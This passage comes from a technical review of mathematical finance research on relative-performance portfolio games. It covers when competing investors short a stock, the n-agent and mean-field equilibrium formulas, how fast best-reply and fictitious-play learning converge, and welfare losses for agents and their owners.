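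Liang and colleagues also prove more generally that, with two agents, an agent's holding increases if either of the two possible returns on its rival's stock increases. They also show that an agent shorts its stock, whatever its rival trades, if the stock needs a more than 50% chance of rising to break even but has a less than 50% chance of rising even in the bull regime.

For an infinite population, Liang and colleagues assume that every stock has a positive premium and find that competition only increases holdings, which is consistent with their two-agent example. The competition term in their infinite-population formula has the same sign as the population's average gain in the bull regime minus its average gain in the bear regime. When all premia are positive, the agents hold their stocks long and do better in the bull regime, so the term is positive. If the population were short on balance,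 it would do better in the bear regime and the term would be negative.

### Stocks that move against the market

An agent can short a stock with a positive premium even if all its rivals' stocks also have positive premia. This happens when its stock tends to fall while the others rise, which means its σ is negative.

Consider a large population of identical agents with δ = 1 and θ = 0.5, whose stocks have a premium of 6%, σ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1. Each of them holds 2 in equilibrium, and population exposure is 0.4. One more agent joins with the same risk tolerance and competition weight, but its stock has a premium of 2%, σ = −0.2 and ν = 0.1. Alone, it would hold 0.4. Its best holding in this population is

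(0.02 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4)/0.05 = −0.4.

The agent shorts as much of its stock as it would buy if it were investing alone. When the common shock is good, its rivals get richer and its own stock tends to fall, so a long position would lose money when the average it must match goes up. The newcomer would short its stock at any competition weight above 0.25.

This case is mathematically the same as the population that was short on balance, because holding a stock with a premium of 6% and σ = −0.2 gives the same gains and losses as shorting one with a premium of −6% and σ = 0.2. If we replaced the −6% stocks in that population with 6% stocks that have σ = −0.2, every premium would be positive, and the 2% agents would still short their stock at competition weights above 0.625.

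Stocks with a negative σ and a positive premium are probably uncommon. An asset that gains when most others lose works as insurance, and standard asset pricing theory suggests that investors will accept a low or even negative premium to own it. But a small positive premium is enough for the example, and the smaller the premium, the sooner the agent shorts.

Much of the literature excludes negative correlation between the agents' stocks. In one example in their slides, Espinosa and Touzi write the correlation as a square, so it cannot be negative. *Competition in fund management and forward relative performance criteria* (Anthropelos, Geng and Zariphopoulou, 2020) allows any correlation between −1 and 1 for two managers who specialize in different stocks, both with positive premia. But its explicit solution is for agents with CRRA utility.

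### Agents that value each other's success

Hu and Zariphopoulou also allow negative competition weights, with no lower limit, and call agents with such weights homophilous. An agent with θ = −0.5 maximizes the expected utility of X + 0.5X̄, so it is better off when the others do well.

A homophilous agent holds less of the stock because it already benefits from the others' holdings. It in effect owns a share of average wealth, whereas a competitive agent owes one. If all agents have θ = −1 and trade a single stock with a premium of 6% and a volatility of 20%, each holds 0.75δ, half the Merton position. With δ = $100, an agent's own $75 and the average holding of $75 together give it the same exposure as a lone agent holding $150.

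Identical homophilous agents never short a stock with a positive premium in this market, because their effective risk tolerance, δ/(1 − θ), is always positive. But a homophilous agent may short it if the other agents are very competitive. Suppose that every agent has a risk tolerance of $100 and the average competition weight is 0.8. The average holding is then $750. An agent with θ = −0.5 benefits from the others' holdings as if it owned half that amount, or $375, itself. It wants a total exposure of only $150, so it shorts $225. In this population, any agent with a weight below −0.2 would short the stock.

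Hu and Zariphopoulou show that when the premium is positive, a homophilous agent holds less stock if the other agents become more risk-tolerant or less homophilous. Both changes lead the others to buy more, which gives the agent more exposure than it wants, so it sells some of its own stock to offset this.

### Is the shorting result new?

Liang and colleagues write that their finding "seems to be new". The claim seems fair if it is limited to an explicit example in which a CARA agent takes market prices as given and shorts a stock with a positive premium to hedge against its rivals. Lacker and Zariphopoulou had already noted that agents with CRRA utility may short a stock. Hu and Zariphopoulou had pointed out that competition can lower a CARA agent's signed holding. In their case, though, competition only enlarges a short position that the agent would take anyway.

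Earlier work found that competition reduces holdings when trading affects prices. In *Equilibrium pricing under relative performance concerns* (2015), agents trade less of a derivative when they care more about relative performance. In *Nash equilibria for relative investors with (non)linear price impact* (2023), CARA agents switch from buying a stock to shorting it once their trades move its price strongly enough, because they can profit by pushing the price down together. The agents in Liang and colleagues' model cannot move prices, so they short for a different reason.

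The example is newer than the idea behind it, which Lacker and Zariphopoulou's formula already implied. Liang and colleagues know of no direct empirical test of whether relative-performance concerns lead investors to short a market they expect to rise.

The usual assumptions are still common. *Robust Nash Equilibria in Competitive Investment and Consumption Games with Relative Performance* (Du, Liang and Wu, 2026) studies CARA agents who know the market's parameters only within certain limits. Although Gechun Liang also worked on the bull-and-bear model, this paper requires positive expected returns, common volatilities of at least zero and competition weights between 0 and 1. These conditions rule out, respectively, rivals with negative premia, stocks that move against the market and agents that value each other's success.

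### Why population exposure never falls

Although competition can make a single agent take less risk, it never reduces the size of the whole population's exposure to the common shock, as long as no competition weight is negative. The proof is short. Population exposure has the absolute size

|M| = |φ|/(1 − ψ).

The number φ does not depend on the competition weights. The number ψ is the average of θσ²/(σ² + ν²), which cannot be negative even when σ is, because σ is squared. Raising any agent's θ therefore raises ψ or leaves it unchanged. As long as ψ is below 1, |M| is at least |φ|, its value without competition.

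This holds even for agents that cut their holdings, because those holdings had partly offset the rest of the population's exposure. Without competition, the 2% agents in the earlier example gain when the market rises, which offsets some of the −6% agents' losses. As the competition weight rises to 0.625, the 2% agents reduce their holding to zero, which removes the offset, and the −6% agents enlarge their short positions. Population exposure doubles in absolute size, from 0.08 to 0.16, while the average absolute holding stays at 0.80.

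The total size of positions can fall even as population exposure to the common shock grows. Suppose that three quarters of the agents trade stocks with a premium of 1% and one quarter trade stocks with a premium of −6%, again with σ = 0.2, ν = 0.1 and δ = 1. Without competition, the 1% agents hold 0.2 and the −6% agents are short 1.2. At a competition weight of about 0.71, the 1% agents hold nothing and the −6% agents are short 1.4. The average absolute holding falls from 0.45 to 0.35, but population exposure rises in absolute size from 0.03 to 0.07. A supervisor who added up position sizes would conclude that the group had become safer, even though average wealth had become more than twice as sensitive to the common shock.

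If the Merton positions cancel exactly, φ is zero and competition has no effect on the holdings. This happens, for example, when half the agents trade stocks with a premium of 2% and the other half trade stocks with a premium of −2%, with the same volatilities and risk tolerances. Average wealth then does not move with the common shock, so the agents have nothing to hedge.

Negative competition weights can make ψ negative, which reduces population exposure below what it would be without comparison. With identical agents in a single-stock market, θ = −1 gives ψ = −1, and the exposure halves.

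Espinosa and Touzi's slides contain an earlier version of the result, for a market with several common shocks in which each agent may trade only some of the assets. All agents have the same risk tolerance and competition weight θ. In a very large population, the exposure to the common shocks splits into separate components, and competition multiplies each one by 1/(1 − θk), where k is between 0 and 1 and depends on which assets the agents may trade. Each multiplier rises with θ whether the premia are positive or negative, so the volatility and expected growth of average wealth both rise in their model.

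Competition can lower expected growth when agents' competition weights differ. In the earlier population, split equally between 2% and −6% stocks, suppose that only the 2% agents compete, with θ = 0.8, while the others have θ = 0. The 2% agents then cut their holding from 0.4 to about 0.02, and the −6% agents stay at −1.2. With δ = $100, population exposure grows from $8 to almost $12 in absolute size, while the average agent's expected gain falls from $4.00 to $3.62 a year.

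## Does it matter how many agents compete, and would they reach the equilibrium?

The number of agents has only a small effect on their holdings, and most of that effect comes from including each agent's own wealth in the average it is compared with. How easily agents could find the equilibrium depends mainly on the feedback ψ. When ψ is close to 1, even agents that always choose their best holding take a long time to reach the equilibrium.

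### The formula for n agents

In a group of n agents, each agent's wealth has weight 1/n in the average. The objective subtracts θ times that average, so each dollar an agent gains raises its score by only 1 − θ/n dollars. Its own shock therefore moves the score by (1 − θ/n)νπ. The common shock still moves the score by σπ − θM, but M now includes the agent's own exposure. The rivals' own shocks no longer cancel completely, but they do not affect the agent's choice because its stock cannot hedge them.

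One more dollar in the stock adds (1 − θ/n)μ to the expected score. The extra penalty for risk also contains the factor 1 − θ/n, which cancels everywhere except in the term for the agent's own shock. The best holding is

π = (δμ + θσM)/[σ² + ν²(1 − θ/n)].

Lacker and Zariphopoulou prove that there is exactly one constant equilibrium when ψₙ is below 1. In that equilibrium, M = φₙ/(1 − ψₙ), where φₙ is the average of δμσ/[σ² + ν²(1 − θ/n)] over the n agents and ψₙ is the average of θσ²/[σ² + ν²(1 − θ/n)]. The only difference from the mean-field formula is the factor 1 − θ/n on the variance of each agent's own shock. If all agents trade one stock, ν is zero, and the number of agents doesn't affect holdings as long as the average risk tolerance and competition weight stay the same.

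For identical agents with separate stocks, the equilibrium holding is

π = δμ/[(1 − θ)σ² + ν²(1 − θ/n)].

The table shows this holding for agents with δ = $100 and θ = 0.5. Each stock has a premium of 6% and a total volatility of 20%, so the Merton position is $150.

| Number of agents | One shared stock | σ = 16%, ν = 12% | No common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $300 | $254 | $200 |
| 10 | $300 | $227 | $158 |
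| 100 | $300 | $221 | $151 |
| Infinitely many | $300 | $221 | $150 |

In the last column, each agent holds δμ/[ν²(1 − θ/n)]. Two agents each hold a third more than the Merton position, although neither can hedge the other's gains, because the objective cancels a quarter of each agent's own gains and losses. This has the same effect as a higher risk tolerance. In a group of one, the average would be the agent's own wealth, so a competition weight of 0.5 would halve its score and it would hold $300 even with no rivals.

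### Leaving the agent out of its own benchmark

Suppose instead that the objective subtracts a share θ′ of the average wealth of the other n − 1 agents, and that the agent's risk tolerance is δ′. The conversion that Lacker and Zariphopoulou give to the original objective is

δ = δ′/[1 + θ′/(n − 1)] and θ = nθ′/(n − 1 + θ′).

With these values, δ/(1 − θ/n) equals δ′. Without a common shock, each agent therefore holds its Merton position, δ′μ/ν², however many rivals it has, and the increase in the last column of the table disappears.

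If the agents are identical, the same substitution removes n from the formula altogether:

π = δ′μ/[(1 − θ′)σ² + ν²].

This is the mean-field holding, even with two agents. Lacker and Zariphopoulou write that it is "not yet clear how to properly interpret" the factor 1 − θ/n, and that changing the benchmark makes no significant difference. For identical agents, however, their own conversion shows that the factor arises only because each agent is included in its own benchmark.

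When agents differ, the size of the group still matters because it changes who each agent's rivals are. Suppose two agents trade the same stock, with risk tolerances of $50 and $150, and each subtracts half of the other's wealth from its own to measure its performance. The cautious agent holds $250 of the stock and the bold one $350. In a large population with equal numbers of each type, they would hold $225 and $375. The cautious agent holds more in the pair because its only rival is bold.

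### One unlike agent in a growing group

Liang and colleagues studied how the number of agents matters in their bull-and-bear model. One "odd" agent competes with N − 1 identical agents, and the average includes all N. The odd agent has a risk aversion of 2, a competition weight of 0.2 and a stock that gains 40% or loses 20%. The others have a risk aversion of 3, a competition weight of 0.5 and stocks that gain 20% or lose 10%. The bull and bear regimes are equally likely, and every stock rises with probability 60% in the bull regime and 40% in the bear.

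Liang and colleagues found that as the group grows, the odd agent holds less and the gap between its holding and the others' narrows. Solving their equations with these inputs gives the following holdings.

| | Odd agent | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 0.644 | 1.044 |
| 10 agents | 0.592 | 0.827 |
| Infinitely many agents | 0.581 | 0.786 |
| No competition | 0.578 | 0.770 |

They explain the decline partly by the law of large numbers. They argue that as the group grows, average wealth becomes less volatile and eventually constant, so the odd agent's holding converges to what it would be without competition. But their own mean-field result contradicts this, because the stocks' separate movements cancel in a large population while the effect of the regime does not. With an average holding of 0.786, average wealth rises by 0.063 in the bull regime and by 0.016 in the bear regime.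 The odd agent hedges against this difference, so its holding converges to 0.581 instead of the 0.578 it would hold without competition.

The gap is tiny because the correlation between any two stocks is only 0.04. If the stocks rose with probability 90% in the bull regime and 10% in the bear regime, the correlation would be 0.64 and the odd agent's holding would converge to 0.650, about an eighth more than without competition.

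The odd agent's holding declines as the number of agents grows because the agent makes up a smaller share of its own benchmark. With two agents, the objective cancels a tenth of the odd agent's gains and losses, and this alone raises its holding from 0.578 to 0.642. If we exclude each agent from its own benchmark and keep the same weights, the odd agent holds about 0.581 whether it has one rival or infinitely many.

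In this example, the odd agent holds less than the majority throughout, and its holding keeps falling. The gap between them narrows because the others, who have a higher competition weight, cut their holdings even more. Liang and colleagues instead attribute the narrowing to a conformity effect, in which the odd agent increasingly follows the majority.

### How close is the mean-field approximation?

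In Lacker and Zariphopoulou's model, agents' holdings in a finite group converge to the mean-field holdings as the group grows, if the mix of agents approaches a fixed distribution. For n identical agents, the difference is roughly proportional to 1/n. If the agents are drawn at random from a varied population, chance differences in the sample can matter much more.

For example, suppose 100 agents trade a single stock and each is equally likely to have a competition weight of 0 or 1. The mean-field formula gives an average holding of $300. In about seven samples out of ten, the average weight lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and the average holding is then between $273 and $333.

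The mean-field holding can also be a good choice in a finite group, even if it is not exactly the equilibrium. For example, if nine of ten agents with σ = 16% and ν = 12% hold the mean-field amount of $221, the tenth agent's best holding is $225. If it holds $221 instead, it loses the equivalent of a third of a cent a year. A set of strategies is called an approximate Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own strategy.

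Researchers have proved similar results for other versions of the game. For agents who know the market's parameters only within limits, Du and colleagues show that the equilibria with finitely many agents converge to the mean-field one, and that the mean-field strategies form an approximate equilibrium in a large group. *Optimal consumption and investment under relative performance criteria with Epstein-Zin utility* (2024) proves both results for agents that also consume part of their wealth. *Variance strikes back* (2025) finds convergence at a rate of 1/N in an example where players weigh the mean of their outcome against its variance.

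This theory has gaps. Liang and colleagues prove convergence for identical agents, and for agents with different preferences that all trade the same stock. They leave open the case in which different agents trade separate stocks, although their own experiment covers such a case. *Mean-field quadratic BSDEs and related mean-field portfolio games of controls* (2026) proves convergence for a more general class of portfolio games, but only by assuming that the finite equilibria exist and that a key measure of their distance from the mean-field solution goes to zero.

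### Repeated best replies

Agents that do not start at the equilibrium need some way to reach it. The simplest way is to carry out the earlier rounds of responses as real trades: all agents observe the current population exposure, switch to their best holdings against it, and repeat. In a large population, exposure then changes from one round to the next according to

M(k+1) = φ + ψM(k).

Each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by ψ. If the agents start at their Merton positions, with M(0) = φ, exposure after k rounds is φ(1 − ψᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − ψ).

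With ψ = 0.32, as in the example with separate stocks, exposure comes within 1% of its equilibrium value after four rounds. With ψ = 0.9, the equilibrium is 10φ, and exposure reaches 6.9φ after ten rounds and comes within 1% of equilibrium after 43. With ψ = 0.99, this takes 458 rounds. At ψ = 1, no equilibrium exists, and exposure grows by φ every round.

If agents with ψ = 0.9 revised their holdings once a month, their exposure would keep rising noticeably for more than three years with no change in their objectives or in the market. In a ten-month trial, exposure would reach only 69% of its eventual level. It would also be hard to tell early on whether the group was approaching a high equilibrium or had none.

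Liang and colleagues prove that this procedure, called Picard iteration, converges from any starting point in their mean-field model when all premia are positive. But best replies can fail to converge if agents value each other's success. With identical agents, a single stock and θ = −1, exposure alternates forever between φ and 0, never reaching the equilibrium of φ/2, because everyone sells when the others hold the stock and buys back when they do not.

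### Replying to the average of the past

In fictitious play, agents respond to the average of everything they have seen so far, so each new round counts for less. *Exploration noise for learning linear-quadratic mean field games* (2021) describes this method as more successful than Picard iteration in mean-field games. In the example with θ = −1, the average of φ and 0 is φ/2, so the agents find the equilibrium after seeing two rounds.

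A long memory slows convergence when ψ is close to 1, because the early rounds keep pulling the average down. With ψ = 0.9 and the same starting point as before, exposure under fictitious play is 3.3φ after ten rounds and only 5.8φ after a thousand. Simple best replies get closer to the equilibrium in ten rounds than fictitious play does in a thousand. Each time the remaining distance halves, the total number of rounds has grown about a thousandfold. Fictitious play converges to the equilibrium in this example, but far too slowly for the equilibrium to be a good forecast of what the agents will hold.

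Common shocks, which are central to these portfolio games, have made it difficult to prove convergence in general. *Exploration noise* could not prove that the standard procedure converges under a common shock, and used a modified version instead. *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026) proves that fictitious play converges to the set of equilibria even with common shocks, though only in a weak mathematical sense. Its theorem covers a general class of games, not portfolio choice specifically. For finite groups, *Convergence of Deep Fictitious Play for Stochastic Differential Games* (Han, Hu and Long, 2020) proves convergence for a version in which neural networks solve each player's problem separately and repeatedly. This method computes an equilibrium when the game's equations are known, but traders need not follow it.

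### What agents need to observe

In the CARA game, an agent needs little information about its rivals. The quantity σM in its best holding is the covariance between its own stock's return and average wealth. If someone publishes average wealth every day, the agent can estimate σM without knowing its rivals' objectives, holdings or number.

In a single-stock market, one day's change in average wealth reveals the average holding. With σ = 16% and ν = 12%, a year of daily figures gives the covariance with a standard error of about 10%, if the rivals' holdings stay the same all year. The premium is much harder to learn. For a stock with 20% volatility and a 6% premium, a year of returns gives an estimate of the premium with a standard error of 20 percentage points. An agent learning from market data would therefore find its competition term long before its Merton position.

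Existing learning algorithms for these games avoid much of this difficulty by training in simulated markets. In *A Continuous-Time Actor-Critic Framework for Jump-Diffusion Controls with Normalizing Flows*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) train between 2 and 25 agents with the same kind of exponential objective, but reward them continuously instead of at a final date. Stock prices can also jump, separately or together. Each agent has one neural network that chooses its holding and another that estimates its future reward. Each agent's state consists of its own wealth and the others' average wealth. In every round, all agents improve their networks against the policies the others used in the previous round.

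Guo and colleagues compare the learned holdings with the equilibrium, which they calculate separately. The typical error, measured as the square root of their relative squared error, is 4% to 18% of the equilibrium holding. With 25 agents it is 16% to 18%, and the longest run takes over 17 hours on one graphics processor. The agents therefore come fairly close to the equilibrium, but there is no proof that they must. The method can in principle learn from observed data alone, but the experiments use simulators with known parameters.

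*A non-zero-sum game with reinforcement learning under mean-variance framework* (2025) takes a similar approach for two agents that weigh the mean of their relative wealth against its variance. Its algorithm feeds the rival's trades into a market simulator and uses the resulting wealth in training. A real trading firm would rarely know its rivals' policies or trades, so neither experiment tests whether separate firms would find the equilibrium from public information.

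Agents' assumptions about their rivals' future behaviour also affect what they learn. Liu (2026), in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning for N-Player Stochastic Differential Games with Exploratory Policies*, studies players that see their rivals' current actions and assume those actions will continue. Such players learn a response to each possible set of current actions, but these responses do not in general form a Nash equilibrium. They may not even be consistent with any single joint pattern of behaviour.

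This assumption would be correct in the constant equilibrium of the CARA game, because no agent changes its holding. It would be wrong while the agents are still adjusting, and it would remain wrong if some of them traded in response to news or to their own gains and losses.

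## Who is worse off when the agents take more risk?

If all the agents trade one stock, competition doesn't make them worse off by their own objective, however large their holdings become. But an owner who cares only about how much money its agent makes can lose all the benefit of having it trade. If the agents trade separate stocks, the agents themselves can also end up worse off, because each one's gains raise the average that the others have to match. These results are easiest to derive for a large population of identical CARA agents whose stocks have positive premia.

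### Certainty equivalents

The certainty equivalent of a risky outcome is the sure sum that an agent considers equally good. The CARA agents in this model maximize their certainty equivalent, which is the mean of the outcome minus its variance divided by 2δ.

A lone agent has a risk tolerance of $100 and trades a stock with a premium of 6% and a total volatility of 20%. Its Merton position is $150, which has an expected gain of $9 a year. After subtracting a risk penalty of $4.50, trading is worth $4.50 a year to the agent.

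A competitive agent cares about its score, X − θX̄, so its certainty equivalent depends on what the others do. Lacker and Zariphopoulou write the highest expected utility that an agent can reach as −exp(−s/δ − ρT), where s is its starting score and

ρ = (μ + θσM/δ)²/[2(σ² + ν²)] − θA/δ − (θM)²/(2δ²).

A is the average agent's expected gain per year. The first term is the value of trading the agent's own stock, including its value as a hedge. The other two terms subtract the average's expected growth and its risk. Multiplying ρ by δ gives the certainty equivalent of one year's change in the score.

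### One shared stock

When all agents trade one stock, ν is zero and the equilibrium values are M = δμ/[(1 − θ)σ] and A = δμ²/[(1 − θ)σ²]. Writing q for θ/(1 − θ), the exponent becomes

ρ = [(1 + q)² − 2q − q²] × μ²/(2σ²) = μ²/(2σ²).

At any competition weight below 1, the certainty equivalent of the agent's score rises by $4.50 a year, the same as for a lone agent's wealth. The hedge exactly cancels what the agent in effect owes and leaves the Merton position, so the score has the same distribution as a lone agent's wealth, apart from the starting level.

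Lacker and Zariphopoulou's published paper gives a larger value for this case, (1 + q²)μ²/(2σ²), because a later line of the derivation omits the last term of ρ. At θ = 0.5, the misprint would double the certainty equivalent to $9 and make competitive agents wrongly appear to do better than lone ones.

In *Nash equilibria for relative investors via no-arbitrage arguments*, Bäuerle and Göll (2021) reach the same conclusion for almost any utility function and for markets where prices can jump. They argue that reproducing a rival's final wealth costs exactly the rival's starting wealth, whatever the rival trades. An agent can therefore set aside θ times the others' average starting wealth to hedge against them and invest the rest as a lone investor would.

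Every agent therefore reaches the highest expected utility it could have under any combination of strategies. This makes the equilibrium Pareto optimal, since no alternative would help one agent without hurting another. Bäuerle and Göll note that maximizing a weighted sum of the agents' utilities gives the equilibrium strategies. In *Expected Utility Maximization for Competitive Agents*, Göll (2023) separately derives a Pareto optimum, as a central planner managing all the portfolios might, and finds that it coincides with the equilibrium. This is unusual because Nash equilibria are not Pareto optimal in general.

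The argument requires the agents to have the same information as well as the same market. Bank and Sedrakjan (2025), in *How much should we care about what others know?*, study investors with power utility who receive private signals just before a stock's price jumps. In their numerical experiments, all investors trade one stock, yet better-informed rivals lower an investor's certainty equivalent. The loss grows from negligible to pronounced as such rivals become more common, and it arises only when signals are both frequent and precise. Trading differently helps the investor little, because an investor cannot copy trades based on unseen signals, so the only effective remedy is to get better information.

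### What the agents would choose together

Suppose that the agents could agree on a common holding, π. The score would then grow by (1 − θ)μπ a year on average. The common shock would move it by (1 − θ)σπ and the agent's own shock by νπ, so its certainty equivalent would be

(1 − θ)μπ − [(1 − θ)²σ² + ν²]π²/(2δ).

The best common holding is therefore

π = δμ(1 − θ)/[(1 − θ)²σ² + ν²].

The holding that would be best for the agents together equals the equilibrium holding, δμ/[(1 − θ)σ² + ν²], when ν is zero. When ν is positive, any competition weight θ above zero makes the equilibrium holding too large. With σ = ν and θ = 0.5, the agents hold 0.67 in equilibrium, in units of δμ/σ², but would do best if they all held 0.4. They would therefore agree to take less risk than agents that ignored each other, who would hold the Merton position of 0.5.

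The difference comes from two effects that each agent has on the others. If one agent puts another dollar into its stock, it raises expected average wealth, which lowers the others' scores by a total of θμ a year. It also makes the average move more with the common shock. This helps the others, because it cancels some of the common gains and losses in their scores. At the equilibrium holding, the two effects leave a net cost to the others of

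θμν²/[(1 − θ)σ² + ν²]

per dollar. With one shared stock, the effects cancel exactly. With a premium of 6%, σ = 16%, ν = 12% and θ = 0.5, each extra dollar costs the others 1.6 cents a year in total, and the agent that invests it ignores this cost.

The table compares the two outcomes in that market for agents with a risk tolerance of $100. The certainty equivalents are yearly gains in the agents' scores. They are comparable only within a row, because changing θ also changes what the score measures.

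| Competition weight | Equilibrium holding | Jointly best holding | Certainty equivalent in equilibrium | Certainty equivalent at the jointly best holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $150 | $150 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| 0.25 | $179 | $156 | $3.44 | $3.52 |
| 0.5 | $221 | $144 | $1.56 | $2.16 |
| 0.8 | $307 | $78 | −$3.60 | $0.47 |
| 1 | $417 | $0 | −$12.50 | $0 |

At θ = 1, the agents care only about relative wealth, and their relative gains always average zero. Any risk they take therefore makes them worse off as a group, and each would pay up to $12.50 a year for all of them to stop trading. But an agreement to hold less would not last without enforcement. At θ = 0.5, for example, an agent whose rivals all kept to $144 would do best to hold $196.

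In this market, the agents also do worse in equilibrium than if they had all stayed at their Merton positions of $150. They can do better in markets where own shocks are small, because larger holdings then mainly add common gains, which the agents partly keep, and common losses, which partly cancel out of their scores. At θ = 0.5, the agents prefer the equilibrium if own shocks make up less than about 15% of each stock's variance.

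Economists call this kind of inefficiency the price of anarchy and usually measure it as the ratio of the total cost in the worst equilibrium to the lowest total cost a central planner could achieve. *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (2018) extends the measure to mean-field games and gives a condition under which an equilibrium's total cost equals the planner's minimum. For identical agents in the CARA game, the corresponding condition is that θ or ν is zero.

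### The owner's loss

Now suppose that each agent trades for an owner who has the same risk tolerance but cares only about absolute wealth. The owner wants the Merton position. In equilibrium the agent holds k times as much, where k = 1/(1 − ψ) and ψ is the feedback, here θσ²/(σ² + ν²). The expected gain is then k times as large and the penalty for risk k² times as large. At the Merton position, the penalty is half the expected gain, so the owner's certainty equivalent is

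2k − k²

times what it would be without competition. It falls to zero at k = 2, which means ψ = 0.5. Beyond that point, the owner would rather the agent did not trade at all.

With one shared stock, ψ equals θ, so the owner keeps 89% of the gain at θ = 0.25. At θ = 0.5 the owner keeps none of it, because the agent expects to make $18 a year instead of $9 but the penalty for risk is also $18.

| Competition weight | Owner's certainty equivalent, one shared stock (σ = 20%) | Owner's certainty equivalent, separate stocks (σ = 16%, ν = 12%) |
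|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| 0.25 | $4.00 | $4.34 |
| 0.5 | $0 | $3.50 |
| 0.8 | −$67.50 | −$0.45 |
| 0.9 | −$360 | −$3.80 |

The owners and the agents therefore fare worst in different markets. With one shared stock, the agents reach the best possible outcome by their own objective, while their owners can suffer very large losses. Own shocks protect the owners by limiting the hedge, but they also make the equilibrium inefficient for the agents. If these shocks make up at least half of each stock's variance, ψ cannot exceed 0.5 and trading is never worse for the owner than not trading.

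An owner who can set its agent's competition weight, θ, can set it to zero. The agent then holds the Merton position whatever its rivals do, and as long as trades do not move prices, the owner's wealth does not depend on the rivals. Owners who care about absolute wealth therefore do not have to respond to rivals' risk-taking, unlike agents with a relative-performance objective. These owners lose when they choose the wrong objective, or when someone else imposes the comparison, such as the organizer of a trading contest or clients who move their money to the best performer.

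### Choosing the competition weight

The owner's proportional loss is [ψ/(1 − ψ)]², which is small when ψ is low and rises steeply as ψ increases. For the owner to lose no more than a tenth of the gain, ψ must stay below about 0.24. That allows a competition weight of up to about 0.24 when the agents share one stock, and up to about 0.375 when σ = 16% and ν = 12%. A weight that is safe for agents in separate markets can therefore be too high for agents that all trade the same stock.

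These limits assume that all agents have the same weight. Suppose an owner gives its agent a weight of 0.5 in a single-stock market where the rivals' weights average 0.8. The agent holds $525 of the stock, and the owner's certainty equivalent is about −$24 a year instead of zero. Making the agent more cautious only partly solves the problem, because it would still hold $375 as a hedge even with almost no risk tolerance. Lowering θ removes the hedge.

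A firm that owns all the agents has different interests from the owner of one. Suppose the firm's risk tolerance is $100 for each agent it runs. The agents' own shocks cancel in its total wealth, so with σ = 16% and ν = 12% it wants each agent to hold δμ/σ², or about $234. Agents that ignore each other hold only $150. A competition weight θ of ν²/σ², here about 0.56, would raise their holdings to the level the firm wants. The firm could also reach that level by keeping θ at zero and setting each agent's risk tolerance to about $156, in which case the agents' holdings wouldn't depend on one another.

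Competition can also help an owner whose agent is too cautious. *Carrot and stick* shows that when investors and fund managers have different attitudes to risk, tying fees to the right benchmark can move the portfolio towards the risk investors want. In the CARA game, agents with a risk tolerance of $50 and a weight of 0.5 would each hold $150 of a shared stock, which is what an owner with a risk tolerance of $100 wants. If their weights rose to 0.8, they would each hold $375.

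### Choosing the benchmark

The owner can also compare the agent with a fixed portfolio instead of with its peers. The agent still hedges against the benchmark, but the benchmark no longer grows when the agents buy more. If the benchmark is $150 in the shared stock, an agent with θ = 0.8 holds $270, compared with $750 when the benchmark is the peer average. The owner's certainty equivalent is $1.62 a year instead of −$67.50. For any weight θ below 1, the owner keeps a positive share of the gain, equal to 1 − θ².

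Admati and Pfleiderer (1997), in *Does It All Add Up?*, show that even with a fixed benchmark, the usual benchmark-based pay generally does not lead managers with private information to choose the best portfolio for the investor. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (1996), their findings suggest that these distortions can waste 20% to 50% of the value of a manager's information. They also found that benchmarks gave managers no more reason to work hard than other pay schemes did.

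Peer comparison may increase effort, which the CARA game leaves out. In the model in *Peer Versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* (Evans, Gómez and colleagues, 2024), managers can adjust their portfolios to cancel the effect of a fixed index on their pay, but not the effect of a peer benchmark, because they don't see their rivals' private information. Peer comparison therefore makes them work harder to gather information, but it also makes their returns stray further from the benchmark.

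Evans and colleagues then collected the pay rules of 1,043 US stock funds from 2006 to 2012. About 71% paid their managers at least partly for performance relative to peers. The portfolios of funds with peer benchmarks differed more from their benchmarks than those of funds that used only an index. Their yearly returns before fees were also 0.5 to 0.78 percentage points higher, after adjusting for risk or for the benchmark. The fund companies chose these pay rules themselves, and those that used peer benchmarks tended to have more sophisticated investors, so the peer benchmarks may not have caused the higher returns.

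Private owners may also benchmark too much if their choices affect one another through prices. *Is There Too Much Benchmarking in Asset Management?* (Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues, 2023) finds that benchmarked managers crowd into the same trades, which makes benchmarking less effective for other investors. Each investor ignores this effect when writing a contract, so investors choose more benchmarking than a social planner would.

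## Does the answer hold for other objectives?

Whether competition raises an agent's holding depends on how its objective measures relative performance. If agents with power utility compare themselves by ratio, competition lowers the holdings of the most risk-tolerant ones. If agents compete for prizes, they may gamble even in a market where taking risk earns no extra expected return.

### Comparing agents by ratio

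Lacker and Zariphopoulou also solve the game for CRRA agents. Each agent's score is now the ratio

X/G^θ,

where G is the geometric average of all agents' final wealth. For two agents with $50 and $200, the geometric average is $100, the square root of the product. Agents that use it in effect compare percentage returns instead of dollar gains. The utility of a score S is S^(1−1/δ)/(1 − 1/δ), or log S if δ = 1. The risk tolerance δ is now a pure number, and π is the fraction of wealth that the agent holds in its stock. With a premium of 6% and a volatility of 20%, the Merton position is 1.5δ, so a lone agent with δ = 0.5 holds 75% of its wealth in the stock and one with δ = 2 borrows to hold 300%.

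If all agents hold constant fractions, the logarithm of the score follows a normal distribution. Volatility slows the growth of log wealth: an agent that gains 50% and then loses 50% has only 75% of its money left. Log wealth therefore grows by πμ − ½(σ² + ν²)π² a year on average. The variance of the log score has the same form as in the CARA game, with M now the average of σπ for fractions of wealth. A CRRA agent maximizes

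πμ − ½(σ² + ν²)π² + ½(1 − 1/δ)[(σπ − θM)² + ν²π²].

An agent with δ below 1 dislikes variation in its log score, because the factor 1 − 1/δ is then negative. It would turn down a bet that doubles or halves its score with equal probability. An agent with δ above 1 would accept this bet, and one with log utility would be indifferent.

The best fraction is

π = [δμ + θ(1 − δ)σM]/(σ² + ν²).

This is the CARA formula with θ(1 − δ) in place of θ. Averaging over the agents gives the equilibrium

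π = δμ/(σ² + ν²) + [θ(1 − δ)σ/(σ² + ν²)] × φ/(1 − ψ),

where φ has the same form as before and ψ is the average of θ(1 − δ)σ²/(σ² + ν²). Since θ(1 − δ) is always below 1, ψ is too. There is therefore exactly one constant equilibrium for any competition weights, even if every agent cares only about relative wealth and all trade the same stock.

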